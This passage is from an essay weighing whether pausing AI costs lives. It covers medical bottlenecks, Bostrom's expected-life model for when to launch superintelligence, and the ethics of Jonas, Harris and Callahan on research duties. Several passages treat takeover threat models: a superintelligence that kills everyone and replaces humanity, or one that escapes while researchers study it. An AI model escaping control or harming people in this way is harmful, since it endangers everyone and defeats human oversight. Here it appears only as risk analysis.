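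Better drugs would surely make some trials faster, but a small trial is worse at finding rare side effects. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, and half the patients in each trial take it. The trial of 2,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one person who suffers the harm, compared with 22 percent for the trial of 500. The vaccines were also unusually quick to test, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups. With Alzheimer's, they would have to wait for people to lose their memories, unless they found an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing face the same problem.

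Approval alone doesn't get a drug to the people who need it. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure most cases for decades. Factories have to make the drug, somebody has to pay for it, and a nurse may have to check that the patient takes it for months. Amodei thinks medicine has a better record of reaching people than most technologies, but he says that wiping out infectious disease everywhere will depend on poverty and inequality.

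AI may itself ease this last bottleneck. Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, says the biggest problem in providing care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. A patient who lives a day's journey from a doctor might gain more from a good AI diagnosis on a phone than from a new drug that the local clinic can't afford.

These bottlenecks also give governments another way to save lives. Amodei complains that bureaucracy adds needless delay to trials. If a government removed a year of it while pausing AI for a year, patients would get new treatments about as soon as they do now. They would still be worse off than if the government had only improved the trials, so the pause would not be free. (Whether governments have a duty to bring cures sooner is another matter.)

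### General models and medical tools

Andreessen objects to "any deceleration" of AI, but patients would lose different things depending on what a government delayed.

| What a government delays | Rentosertib | MAI-DxO | Amodei's powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training more capable general models | The trial continues | Hospitals can try it with today's models, but it improves more slowly | Comes later |
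| Building new specialised medical tools | The trial continues, but similar drugs come later | New medical versions come later | Comes on time, unless it counts as a medical tool |
| Using systems that companies have already released | The trial continues | Stops | Probably comes later, since researchers lose today's models |

A supporter of the first kind of delay can fairly say that much medical AI would continue. Insilico found rentosertib with its own drug-discovery software, and Amodei himself calls AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a narrow tool. Suppose specialised tools and today's models could prevent 2 percentage points of the 5 percent of deaths in the example. A one-year pause on general models would then delay prevention of only the remaining 3 percent, leading to 1.86 million deaths if the whole delay reached patients, or 186,000 if a tenth of it did.

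That reply doesn't refute Amodei's forecast. He says he means AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, runs them and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing data. Such work requires the broad ability that a pause on general models would hold back. If he is right, most of the lives at stake belong to the 3 percent, and the split should be more uneven than the one above.

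Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how far medicine already depends on general models. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) says that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting" and that Microsoft's panel of agents adds to what they can do. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the best results came from two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A pause on more capable models would deprive such systems of future improvements. But OpenAI has already released both models, so hospitals could use the pause to test whether an AI that does well on written cases also helps patients.

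A government might try to keep the benefits by exempting medical AI from a pause. This is easy for a program that reads scans. It is harder for a frontier model, which may be able to do a great deal besides medicine. Microsoft is creating a "frontier AI model for healthcare" with the Mayo Clinic, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Some medical abilities are also dangerous, because a system that can design a vaccine may also be able to work out how to make a virus spread faster. And any company could call its next general model a medical one. To make the exemption work, a regulator would have to test what each model can do.

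## Accepting catastrophic risk for the sake of people alive today

If a better AI would save millions of lives a year, people might reasonably accept some danger to get it sooner. Deciding how much is harder when the danger is that everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works this out in detail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He concludes that launching it could be worth the risk for the people alive today even if it had a high chance of killing all of them. Few readers expected this from Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make researchers worry about extinction.

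### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as its opponents sometimes do. A player who puts the gun down is safe, but people would keep dying without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within several decades. He compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who probably won't die today but whose risk adds up. Surgery could kill the patient or give them many more years in better health. It might be sensible to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

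This describes each individual's position fairly well, but humanity's much less well, because the species carries on as people die and others are born. An ordinary operation that fails also doesn't kill the patient's children, as an AI catastrophe could.

Bostrom argues from a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might be born later, for a possible later paper. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

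### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He estimates that without it the average person would live another 40 years, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He supposes that with it everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

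Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be a person's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once beats never launching if

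*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If the yearly chance of dying, *m*, stays constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so this gives the same limits as before when quality of life doesn't change. If life became twice as good, the 33 percent limit would rise to 67 percent, but the 97 percent limit would rise only to 98.6 percent.

The limit depends heavily on how much people gain from very long lives. Someone who thinks living past 70 or so adds little will set it much lower, and if the extra years were worth nothing and life got no better, the limit would be zero. Bostrom thinks old people may seem to have had enough of life only because they are ill and have lost abilities that superintelligence could restore. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence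 that old people want to live another year, but very weak evidence of how much risk anyone would accept to live for many centuries.

Average life expectancy can also rise a lot when few people benefit. If only one person in ten got the treatments, the average after a successful launch would still be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would be about 77 percent. The other nine in ten would then face a risk of up to 77 percent and live no longer even if the launch succeeded.

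### When another year's wait pays

Researchers may be able to make superintelligence safer while people wait, so Bostrom also asks how long to delay the launch. A person gets the long life only by surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe from launching now, and *d* the amount by which another year's research would reduce it. Launching now gives the person a chance of 1 − *P*. Waiting a year is better if

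(1 − *m*₀) × (1 − *P* + *d*) > 1 − *P*.

Multiplying this out and dropping the tiny product of *m*₀ and *d* leaves

*d* / (1 − *P*) > *m*₀.

As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile when the amount by which the risk of catastrophe falls that year, divided by the chance of success, is greater than the chance of dying that year.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would cut it to 18 percent and raise the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. But someone with 40 years of life expectancy has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, which is also 2.5 percent. The two effects nearly cancel, so launching now gives each person an 80 percent chance of the long life, and waiting a year gives 0.975 × 0.82, or 79.95 percent. The ordinary life they enjoy in the meantime is just enough to favour a short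 wait.

Bostrom's appendix gives the exact answer. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is zero or less. In the example it comes to about eight months, when the risk would still be nearly 19 percent.

Missing this date by a few years makes very little difference to life expectancy. On the same assumptions, life expectancy is 1,120 years if people launch at once, 1,121 if they wait eight months and 1,094 if they wait five years. Waiting five years shortens life expectancy by about 2 percent, but it reduces the chance of killing everyone from 20 percent to under 12 percent.

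These are some of Bostrom's other results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| A hundredth | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| A tenth | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| A half | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
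| Nine tenths | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety research makes slow but useful progress. If it makes none, waiting gains nothing, and if it is very fast, people don't have to wait long.

But the calculation makes waiting look worse than it is, because it assumes that people die at the same rate at every age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the people alive. His model has 2.5 percent dying each year, or about 200 million. Forty years may be a fair estimate of how long the average person has left, but most deaths among people alive today are decades away and wouldn't happen during a short delay. If we use the actual death rate and allow for today's population getting older, the best wait in the worked case is nine or ten years instead of eight months,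 and by then the risk would be about 7 percent.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the worked example, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year should want to launch at once, while a healthy 20-year-old should be willing to wait many years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should launch earlier. That assumes the poor would get the new medicine about as soon as everyone else, but new medicines often reach them later.

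### Discounting, caution and tests

Bostrom then adds further assumptions to the model. In each row below, the risk falls by a tenth a year.

| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| Future years count for less, at 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
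| The same again, and people dislike gambling with their lives | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years |

Discounting matters more than these waiting times suggest. At a rate of 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life count as only about 33, and an expected 40 years as about 18. If quality of life doesn't change, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

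Bostrom allows for risk aversion, noting that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He takes his measure of risk aversion from health economics, and it is fairly mild. Before any discounting, it implies that a person with 40 years left would accept the toss if heads left them with a little over 100 years, which many people would refuse.

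In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a test each time they have cut it by a fifth. A system with an 80 percent risk fails eight tests in ten. One with a 20 percent risk fails two in ten and one with a 10 percent risk fails one in ten, so a few tests can't reliably tell those two apart.

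Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, good results give people a reason to launch sooner, so testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

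### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom often favours a pause of months or a few years after researchers have built a superintelligence but before anyone uses it widely. During the pause, they can study the system itself instead of guessing which findings from weaker systems will carry over. They can watch how it fails under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects safety to improve quickly at first, then more slowly as they run out of easy problems.

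In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then by 25 percent over the next year, and after that by 5 percent a year. A risk of 20 percent would drop to about 14 percent in under four months and to 10.5 percent a year later. Waiting another year would reduce it by only half a percentage point. Dividing that reduction by the 89.5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives less than 0.6 percent, which is below even the actual yearly death rate, so people should launch after 1.3 years. Bostrom's full calculation gives the same pause.

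He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would even build the system faster, so that the period of fast safety research comes sooner.

This advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has yet seen, at rates Bostrom chose for illustration. His model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. In practice, a system that could kill everyone might escape while researchers were studying it, or somebody might steal it. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, and he favours a shorter pause for that reason.

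Better medicine from another source would favor a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is, although it could change his answer more than almost anything else.

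Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move to the military, where outsiders can't see it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and their successors felt the same.

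Bostrom is less worried about a leading company that uses its head start to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that several of his warnings are about failed attempts to pause rather than pauses themselves. That is true, but an official deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

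### Killing 97 percent of people for certain

Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. On the simple model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Both average 42 years per person, which is more than 40. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the certain killing abhorrent. Yet it is the better option for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors could have children.

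Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level. It leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling, though his later models include some of these considerations. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would give everyone the same chance but would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and many people object to that inequality.

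His first point is fair, but the later models still involve trading some people's deaths against other people's extra years. In the worked case, people launch with a risk of nearly 19 percent, which by the footnote's reasoning is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people. The distinction between killing people and putting them at risk helps his case more. We don't treat a surgeon whose patient dies as a murderer, though surgeons normally need the patient's permission. "Letting technology advance" is also a generous description of launching a system that might kill everyone, since somebody has to decide to launch it.

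### Who agrees to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He would instead ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which he doubts would be easy to get. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000.

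The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the online discussion. He said that Bostrom's patient has no say, because a planner decides on the operation by adding up years of life. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help. He argued that with AI, too, one can study how different choices would affect different interests without settling who ought to choose. He also expects that the people who actually decide won't be those with the most legitimate claim to do so.

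This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. A majority vote wouldn't fully meet it either. If 60 percent of the world agreed to a launch, more than 3 billion people would face the risk without agreeing to it, many of them children. Bostrom could reply that nobody asks dying patients whether they consent to a delay. Those patients do have a complaint, but someone who refuses to gamble with other people's lives isn't usually wronging the people who would have benefited.

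### The wish that humanity should continue

Kulveit also pointed out that people alive now want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, including for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought the wish for the world to go on belonged in an impersonal analysis. But, as Häggström says, he is alive today and cares about future generations, and even a person-affecting view could count that concern.

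Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, and was confident they would call it a catastrophe. He also observed that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything on a slim hope of immortality. Suppose an alchemist in 1600 had offered a potion with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing them all. Under the simple model, they should have drunk it, because 5 percent of 1,400 years is 70 years, but then none of us would probably be here.

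Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and often leave future taxpayers with the debt. Habryka responded that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

Another commenter cited a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues. People asked in the plainest way didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, but many more did when told that the future would otherwise be very good. So the wish that humanity continue seems real but rather weak until people think about what they would lose.

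Even a weak wish to protect future generations could greatly lengthen the wait before launching superintelligence. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the reader's example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent. The reader also found a mistake in Bostrom's results. With a 95 percent risk that falls by a hundredth a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14. Nobody has shown that people would give up 10 percent, but Bostrom's short delays depend on people being willing to give up almost nothing.

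Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it overall. He describes it as one possible party in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory gets seats according to how likely it is to be true. Häggström suspects that this allows Bostrom to disown conclusions that others will use to justify an AI race. But philosophers often work out what follows from views they don't hold, and there is nothing wrong with that. Habryka had a better complaint, that Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count.

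### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom had taken the impersonal view in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that delaying technology loses the many good lives people could have lived with it. But the future could last billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of it, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could last a billion years, for instance, 10 million years is 1 percent of the total.

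In the worked case, the best delay depends heavily on whose lives count. For someone who cares only about people alive today, waiting is dangerous because they may die before the launch. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, the main danger is that something else wipes out humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, the Stern Review's figure, and that a successful launch would remove the danger. Replacing 2.5 percent with 0.1 percent in the rule for waiting makes the best delay about 29 years. The risk at launch would then be just under 1 percent, and humanity's overall chance of getting through would rise from 80 to 96 percent. At today's rate, though, 1.8 billion people would die during the wait.

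The impersonal view can also lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that, assuming about 10 quadrillion future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström said in 2016 that the thought of politicians taking that claim literally made him extremely uneasy, so loyalty to the old papers doesn't explain his objection to the new one.

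Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that raises incomes by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6 percent of their consumption, less than the 10 percent they gain, so they should run the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. On one common assumption about how quickly extra money comes to matter less, they reach that point after 40 years, with a total risk of about a third. On a more cautious assumption, they reach it in less than five years, with a total risk of around 4 percent.

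Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. Jones finds such high risks acceptable partly because switching off the AI means losing its growth forever, for later generations as well. In *Astronomical Waste*, people still get the benefits after a delay. The impersonal view therefore supports waiting much more strongly than it supports giving up AI permanently.

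However, it isn't necessarily an argument for keeping human beings. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts an asteroid, which would kill everyone and leave no civilisation behind, with a superintelligence that kills everyone but might then build a civilisation of its own. Someone who cares only about how much good there is in the universe would have to ask whether the machines' lives were good, and might not much mind the replacement. Jonas would mind, because he thinks we have a duty to preserve humanity itself, even if its replacements would be happy.

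Bostrom's disagreement with Jonas is therefore largely about whether anything matters beyond the people now alive. If nothing does, the comparison with surgery is fair, and Bostrom's gamble resembles the desperate ones that Jonas permits to avert something terrible, though whether ordinary death is terrible in that sense is a separate question. If humanity's survival matters too, the launch breaks Jonas's ban on staking the whole species. Bostrom's impersonal view is much closer to Jonas's, since under it people should wait until the risk is very low. But they could still launch in the worked case at a risk of just under 1 percent, which Jonas would forbid if the danger were well grounded.

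## Whether faster medical progress is a duty

Andreessen and Bostrom both count the deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented as a harm of waiting. Jonas answered a version of this argument in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969). He wrote that progress is "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and that its tempo "has nothing sacred about it". He thought slower progress against disease would be grievous for people whose own illness stayed incurable, but wouldn't threaten society. He thought society would be threatened if a ruthless pursuit of progress wore away its moral values.

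### Experiments on people who never agreed

Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing* explains what prompted Jonas to write about how doctors recruit research subjects. In 1966 the anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher described 22 cases in which American researchers experimented on people who didn't know the risks, or didn't know they were in an experiment. Beecher wanted scientists to reform their own work before outsiders restricted it, but he also argued that society could "ill afford to discard" the organs and tissues of hopelessly unconscious patients. Another physician, Walsh McDermott, said in 1967 that the public widely accepts that "society has rights too", as when a draft board sends someone to war. Jonas attacked this way of thinking at a conference in September 1968.

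Jonas argued that an experiment reduces a person to a passive sample, and that signing a consent form doesn't change this. The subject has to understand the purpose of the research and adopt it as their own. Researchers should therefore look first for volunteers who are healthy, educated and highly motivated. They should recruit sick people only reluctantly and only to study the disease they have, and never use unconscious people. Jonas knew that these rules would slow medical progress, and he thought the delay was justified.

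So Jonas's remark about progress addresses only whether the needs of the sick entitle society to override the protection of research subjects. Anyone who uses it to defend a halt to AI has to show that going ahead would also wrong people. That isn't hard for a system that might escape control, because its developers would be experimenting on eight billion people, few of whom understand the project and fewer of whom have adopted its purpose as their own. Barry Marshall swallowed bacteria to find out whether they cause stomach ulcers, but a developer can't test such a system on himself alone.

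The comparison is weak, though, because experimenting on people without their knowledge wrongs them even if it doesn't harm them, while the case against launching an AI depends on a danger that may not exist. The argument therefore works only where there is good reason to expect the danger, and it doesn't apply to a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

The delay that Jonas defended was also modest. The American bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who took his side in *Is Research a Moral Obligation?* (2003), describes it as a small but necessary loss of time to safeguards for research subjects. If Amodei is right that AI could fit most of a century of medical progress into a decade, a long halt to AI would delay medicine far more than those safeguards did, so someone can accept the safeguards without having to accept the halt.

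### Whether society has to be in danger

Jonas called the aim of medical research "melioristic", meaning that it improves on what people already have instead of preserving it. He thought such a goal "in a sense gratuitous" unless the present state is intolerable. Callahan applies this exception to epidemics that spread fast, kill thousands of young people and wreck the life of a society. AIDS qualifies, but he thinks cancer and heart disease do not, at least in developed countries.

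Suppose two diseases each kill 100,000 people a year in the same country. One kills them all within three weeks, overwhelming hospitals and closing schools, while the other kills about 270 people a day all year. Only the first threatens society, but its victims lose no more than the other's do. Jonas wanted to know whether a government can suspend people's rights in an emergency. Danger to society may be a sensible test for that, but it is a poor measure of how much the deaths matter. Jonas seems to have seen this, since he adds in the essay that a disease that poses no danger to society is no less of a human misfortune.

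The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, discussed the essay in 2002 (transcript in *Toward a "Richer Bioethics" 4*). Rebecca Dresser, one of its members, said that people had come to treat progress as almost mandatory, partly because AIDS activists and later patient groups had demanded research on their diseases. She added that people wanted progress in the form of new treatments more than they wanted to provide the health care, housing and schooling that already exist.

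Janet Rowley, another member, thought Jonas had left out the patients. Many people with cancer have tried every standard treatment and are desperate for something new. She said that doctors owe their success against childhood leukaemia to patients like these. Her colleague Alfonso Gómez-Lobo pointed out that Jonas did allow for them. Jonas didn't count an untested therapy as experimentation if a doctor tried it because the tested ones had failed.

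By that reasoning, a dying patient may take an unproven drug designed by an AI, because the patient both bears the risk and stands to benefit. That doesn't permit anyone to launch a superintelligence for the patient's sake, because everyone else would bear the risk too. Dresser also reported that early cancer trials directly benefit only about 4 to 6 percent of participants, and that the benefit may be no more than a smaller tumour, yet many participants keep hoping to be helped. If desperate people so easily misjudge a gamble with their own lives, their eagerness is weak evidence that a much larger gamble is worth taking.

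### Harris's case for a duty

The British bioethicist John Harris took the opposite view to Jonas. In *Scientific research is a moral duty*, Harris (2005) argues that people have a duty to support medical research and sometimes to take part in it. He gives two reasons.

Harris bases the duty to further research partly on the duty not to harm others. He thinks we are responsible for a serious harm if we could have prevented it without unreasonable sacrifice and didn't. Because curing disease often requires research, he concludes that we have a duty to further it by volunteering, paying for it or supporting it politically.

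His other reason is fairness. Nearly everyone alive has benefited from research, and even people who have never had a vaccination are safer because others have. Someone who accepts these benefits and contributes nothing is a free rider. Harris compares taking part in research to jury service, which takes at least ten days of a British citizen's time if a court calls them. He concludes that compulsory participation could be justified in principle, though he doesn't propose it and would much rather persuade people.

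Harris barely engages with Jonas. He cites the 1969 essay once, in a reference attached to the remark that people who refuse to contribute should expect to forgo future advances, and he doesn't mention Jonas's claim that progress is optional. He says he is arguing against a "precautionary approach" in which people consider dangers more likely and more serious than benefits. Jonas's position is slightly different, because under his priority of the bad prognosis people should act on the worse forecast but remain free to believe the better one.

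Harris's conditions matter more for AI than his disagreement with Jonas. He defends serious, well-designed research with informed subjects and small risks. He says it is surely unethical to watch three million people die of AIDS in a year without acting, but the action he has in mind wouldn't risk lives and would involve only people who had agreed to it. Where the dangers to subjects are significant, he thinks conscripting them would almost certainly be unfair, however great the benefit to others. A company that exposed the whole world to a serious risk of death would be conscripting everybody. Harris's argument gives people a reason to join a trial of an AI-designed drug, but by his own standards it doesn't justify launching an AI system that might kill everyone.

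The appeal to fairness has a similar limit. *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, a critique by Iain Brassington, separates the complaint about free riders from the claim that we have to maintain the institutions that sustain us. Both give people a reason to keep medical research going, but neither establishes how fast it should go. A hospital that takes two more years to find a treatment is still maintaining the institution. Letting a company risk other people's health is also an odd way to repay the volunteers who risked their own.

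### A duty that nobody can claim

Callahan mainly argues that helping medical research is an imperfect duty. A perfect duty is one that someone has a right to demand, as a lender who is owed $100 can demand the money. An imperfect duty, such as charity, has no matching right. People who never help anyone deserve blame, but no particular person can demand their help. In the same way, Callahan says, a cancer patient can't demand that a given scientist work on that cancer, or that a given taxpayer fund the work. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* makes the same reply to Harris, while agreeing that research is an important social good.

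This leaves people a lot of freedom in how they do good. Callahan notes that money spent on research could have gone to public health, education or other sciences. A government that paused AI and spent the savings on tuberculosis clinics could say it was still doing its duty to the sick, and it might well save more of them.

An imperfect duty lets people choose which good works to do, but it doesn't entitle them to prevent other people's. A scientist who would rather teach than look for a cure wrongs nobody. A government needs a much stronger justification to forbid all scientists from looking for one.

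Callahan also grants the sick more than his talk of imperfect duties suggests. He accepts that if a society guarantees care to people with treatable diseases, in order to give everyone a fair chance in life, then people with untreatable diseases can argue that justice requires research on theirs. But he adds that governments have to ration research money as they ration care, and that they shouldn't develop treatments only the rich will be able to buy. Even with these conditions, accepting a claim of justice brings him closer to Harris.

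### Letting someone drown and stopping the rescuer

The harshest critics of delay equate failing to save people with killing them. Andreessen calls this failure a form of murder, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg once told Callahan that the blood of people who die for want of research will be on the hands of those who don't do it.

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to not throw him a rope, even if he drowns either way. This distinction is worth keeping because if letting someone die were as bad as killing, anybody who paid for a holiday instead of buying mosquito nets would be as bad as a killer. A surgeon would also be free to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Jonas spends much of his essay objecting to the idea that saving more lives justifies sacrificing someone.

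As Steel's argument about regulation showed, a company that holds back its own model may be able to use this distinction in its defence, but a government that bans the model can't. If a police officer grabs the arm of a bystander who is about to throw the drowning man a rope, and the man dies, the officer has done more than fail to rescue him. The man's family could fairly say that the officer caused his death.

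Now suppose that the rope is tied to the gate of a dam, and that pulling it may flood the village downstream. The officer can be right to stop the bystander even though the man drowns. But the officer needs good evidence of the flood risk, and the more people are drowning, the better that evidence has to be. The officer must also let the bystander use any other rope, and must stop holding the bystander back once someone unties this one from the gate.

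So the distinction between harming and failing to help rebuts the charge of murder, but the deaths still count as a reason against a halt, and whoever imposes it has to be able to justify them. The sick person's claim is weaker than the drowning man's, though, because the rope already exists, while the cure that a halt delays has only been predicted.

### The patient with a name

People will often spend more to save one dying patient they can identify than to prevent ten deaths among strangers. This is understandable but hard to defend as a principle. If a hospital could use the same money either to save one named patient or to vaccinate a town and prevent ten deaths, the ten people would be just as real as the patient, even though nobody would ever learn who they were.

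A better argument for the named patient is that the patient's risk is concentrated. Somebody with a fatal disease may face a 90 percent chance of dying within five years, while launching an AI might add a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for everyone else. The patient has far more at stake than any other individual, which seems a reason to favour the patient when the totals are close. But across the whole world, that small added risk amounts to eight million expected deaths. If the patient's supporters reply that there are millions of other patients too, their argument no longer depends on the patient being named.

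In the case of AI, the contrast between known and unknown victims is partly mistaken. We can name people who are ill today, but we can't say which of them an earlier cure would have reached in time. A halt is supposed to protect everyone now alive, and we could name them too. They include the patients, though someone with a year to live has less to lose. A halt is also supposed to protect people who haven't been born, whom nobody can name and whom Jonas cared about most.

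### Whether future people are owed cures

Jonas denied that our duty to future people includes finding cures for them. In 1969 he wrote that they have a right to "an unplundered planet" but not to "new miracle cures". He thought that we wouldn't wrong them by leaving arthritis uncured, "unless by sheer neglect".

His later work makes this harder to maintain. By 1979 he held that responsibility for the future "must be independent of any idea of a right" (quoted in Philosophy World Democracy). If so, we may have a duty to look for cures even though future people have no right to them. His model of responsibility, according to the Claremont Review of Books, was parents' selfless care for their children, who give nothing back. Parents are obliged to get medicine for a sick child.

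Parents aren't obliged to discover a medicine that doesn't exist, and this is probably the best defence of Jonas's view. A closer case would be a parent who is a chemist, has a promising compound for the child's disease, and drops the project out of boredom. That would be neglect, and Jonas's own exception seems to cover it. His duty to the future therefore includes a duty not to carelessly abandon the search for cures.

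A government that imposes a halt to keep humanity alive isn't being careless. On Jonas's principles, survival has to come first because nobody can cure people who never exist, and no sensible parent would risk all their children's lives for an arthritis remedy. But if officials let the halt continue for years after the danger had passed because nobody bothered to review it, future patients would have the kind of complaint that Jonas recognised.

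### Death and the years that count

Jonas also questioned how much people gain by living longer. He lectured on the subject in Amsterdam in March 1991, when he was 87. The lecture appeared in English in 1992 as *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* and in Portuguese in 2009 as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*.

The burden is that a living thing may die at any moment, because it has to keep taking in matter from outside to stay alive, and the blessing is that it must eventually die. As in his 1972 lecture, Jonas argues that death makes room for newcomers, who see the world with fresh eyes. He adds that an individual's memory is finite, so people who lived for many centuries would have to either lose their past, and with it their sense of who they are, or live in the past and stop taking in the present.

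If Jonas is right, arguments for speed that rely on very long lives become much weaker. Nearly all of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation lie beyond any ordinary lifespan, and Jonas would see little benefit in them and perhaps a loss.

We can check the point about newcomers with simple arithmetic, assuming a population that stays at 8 billion and in which hardly any children die.

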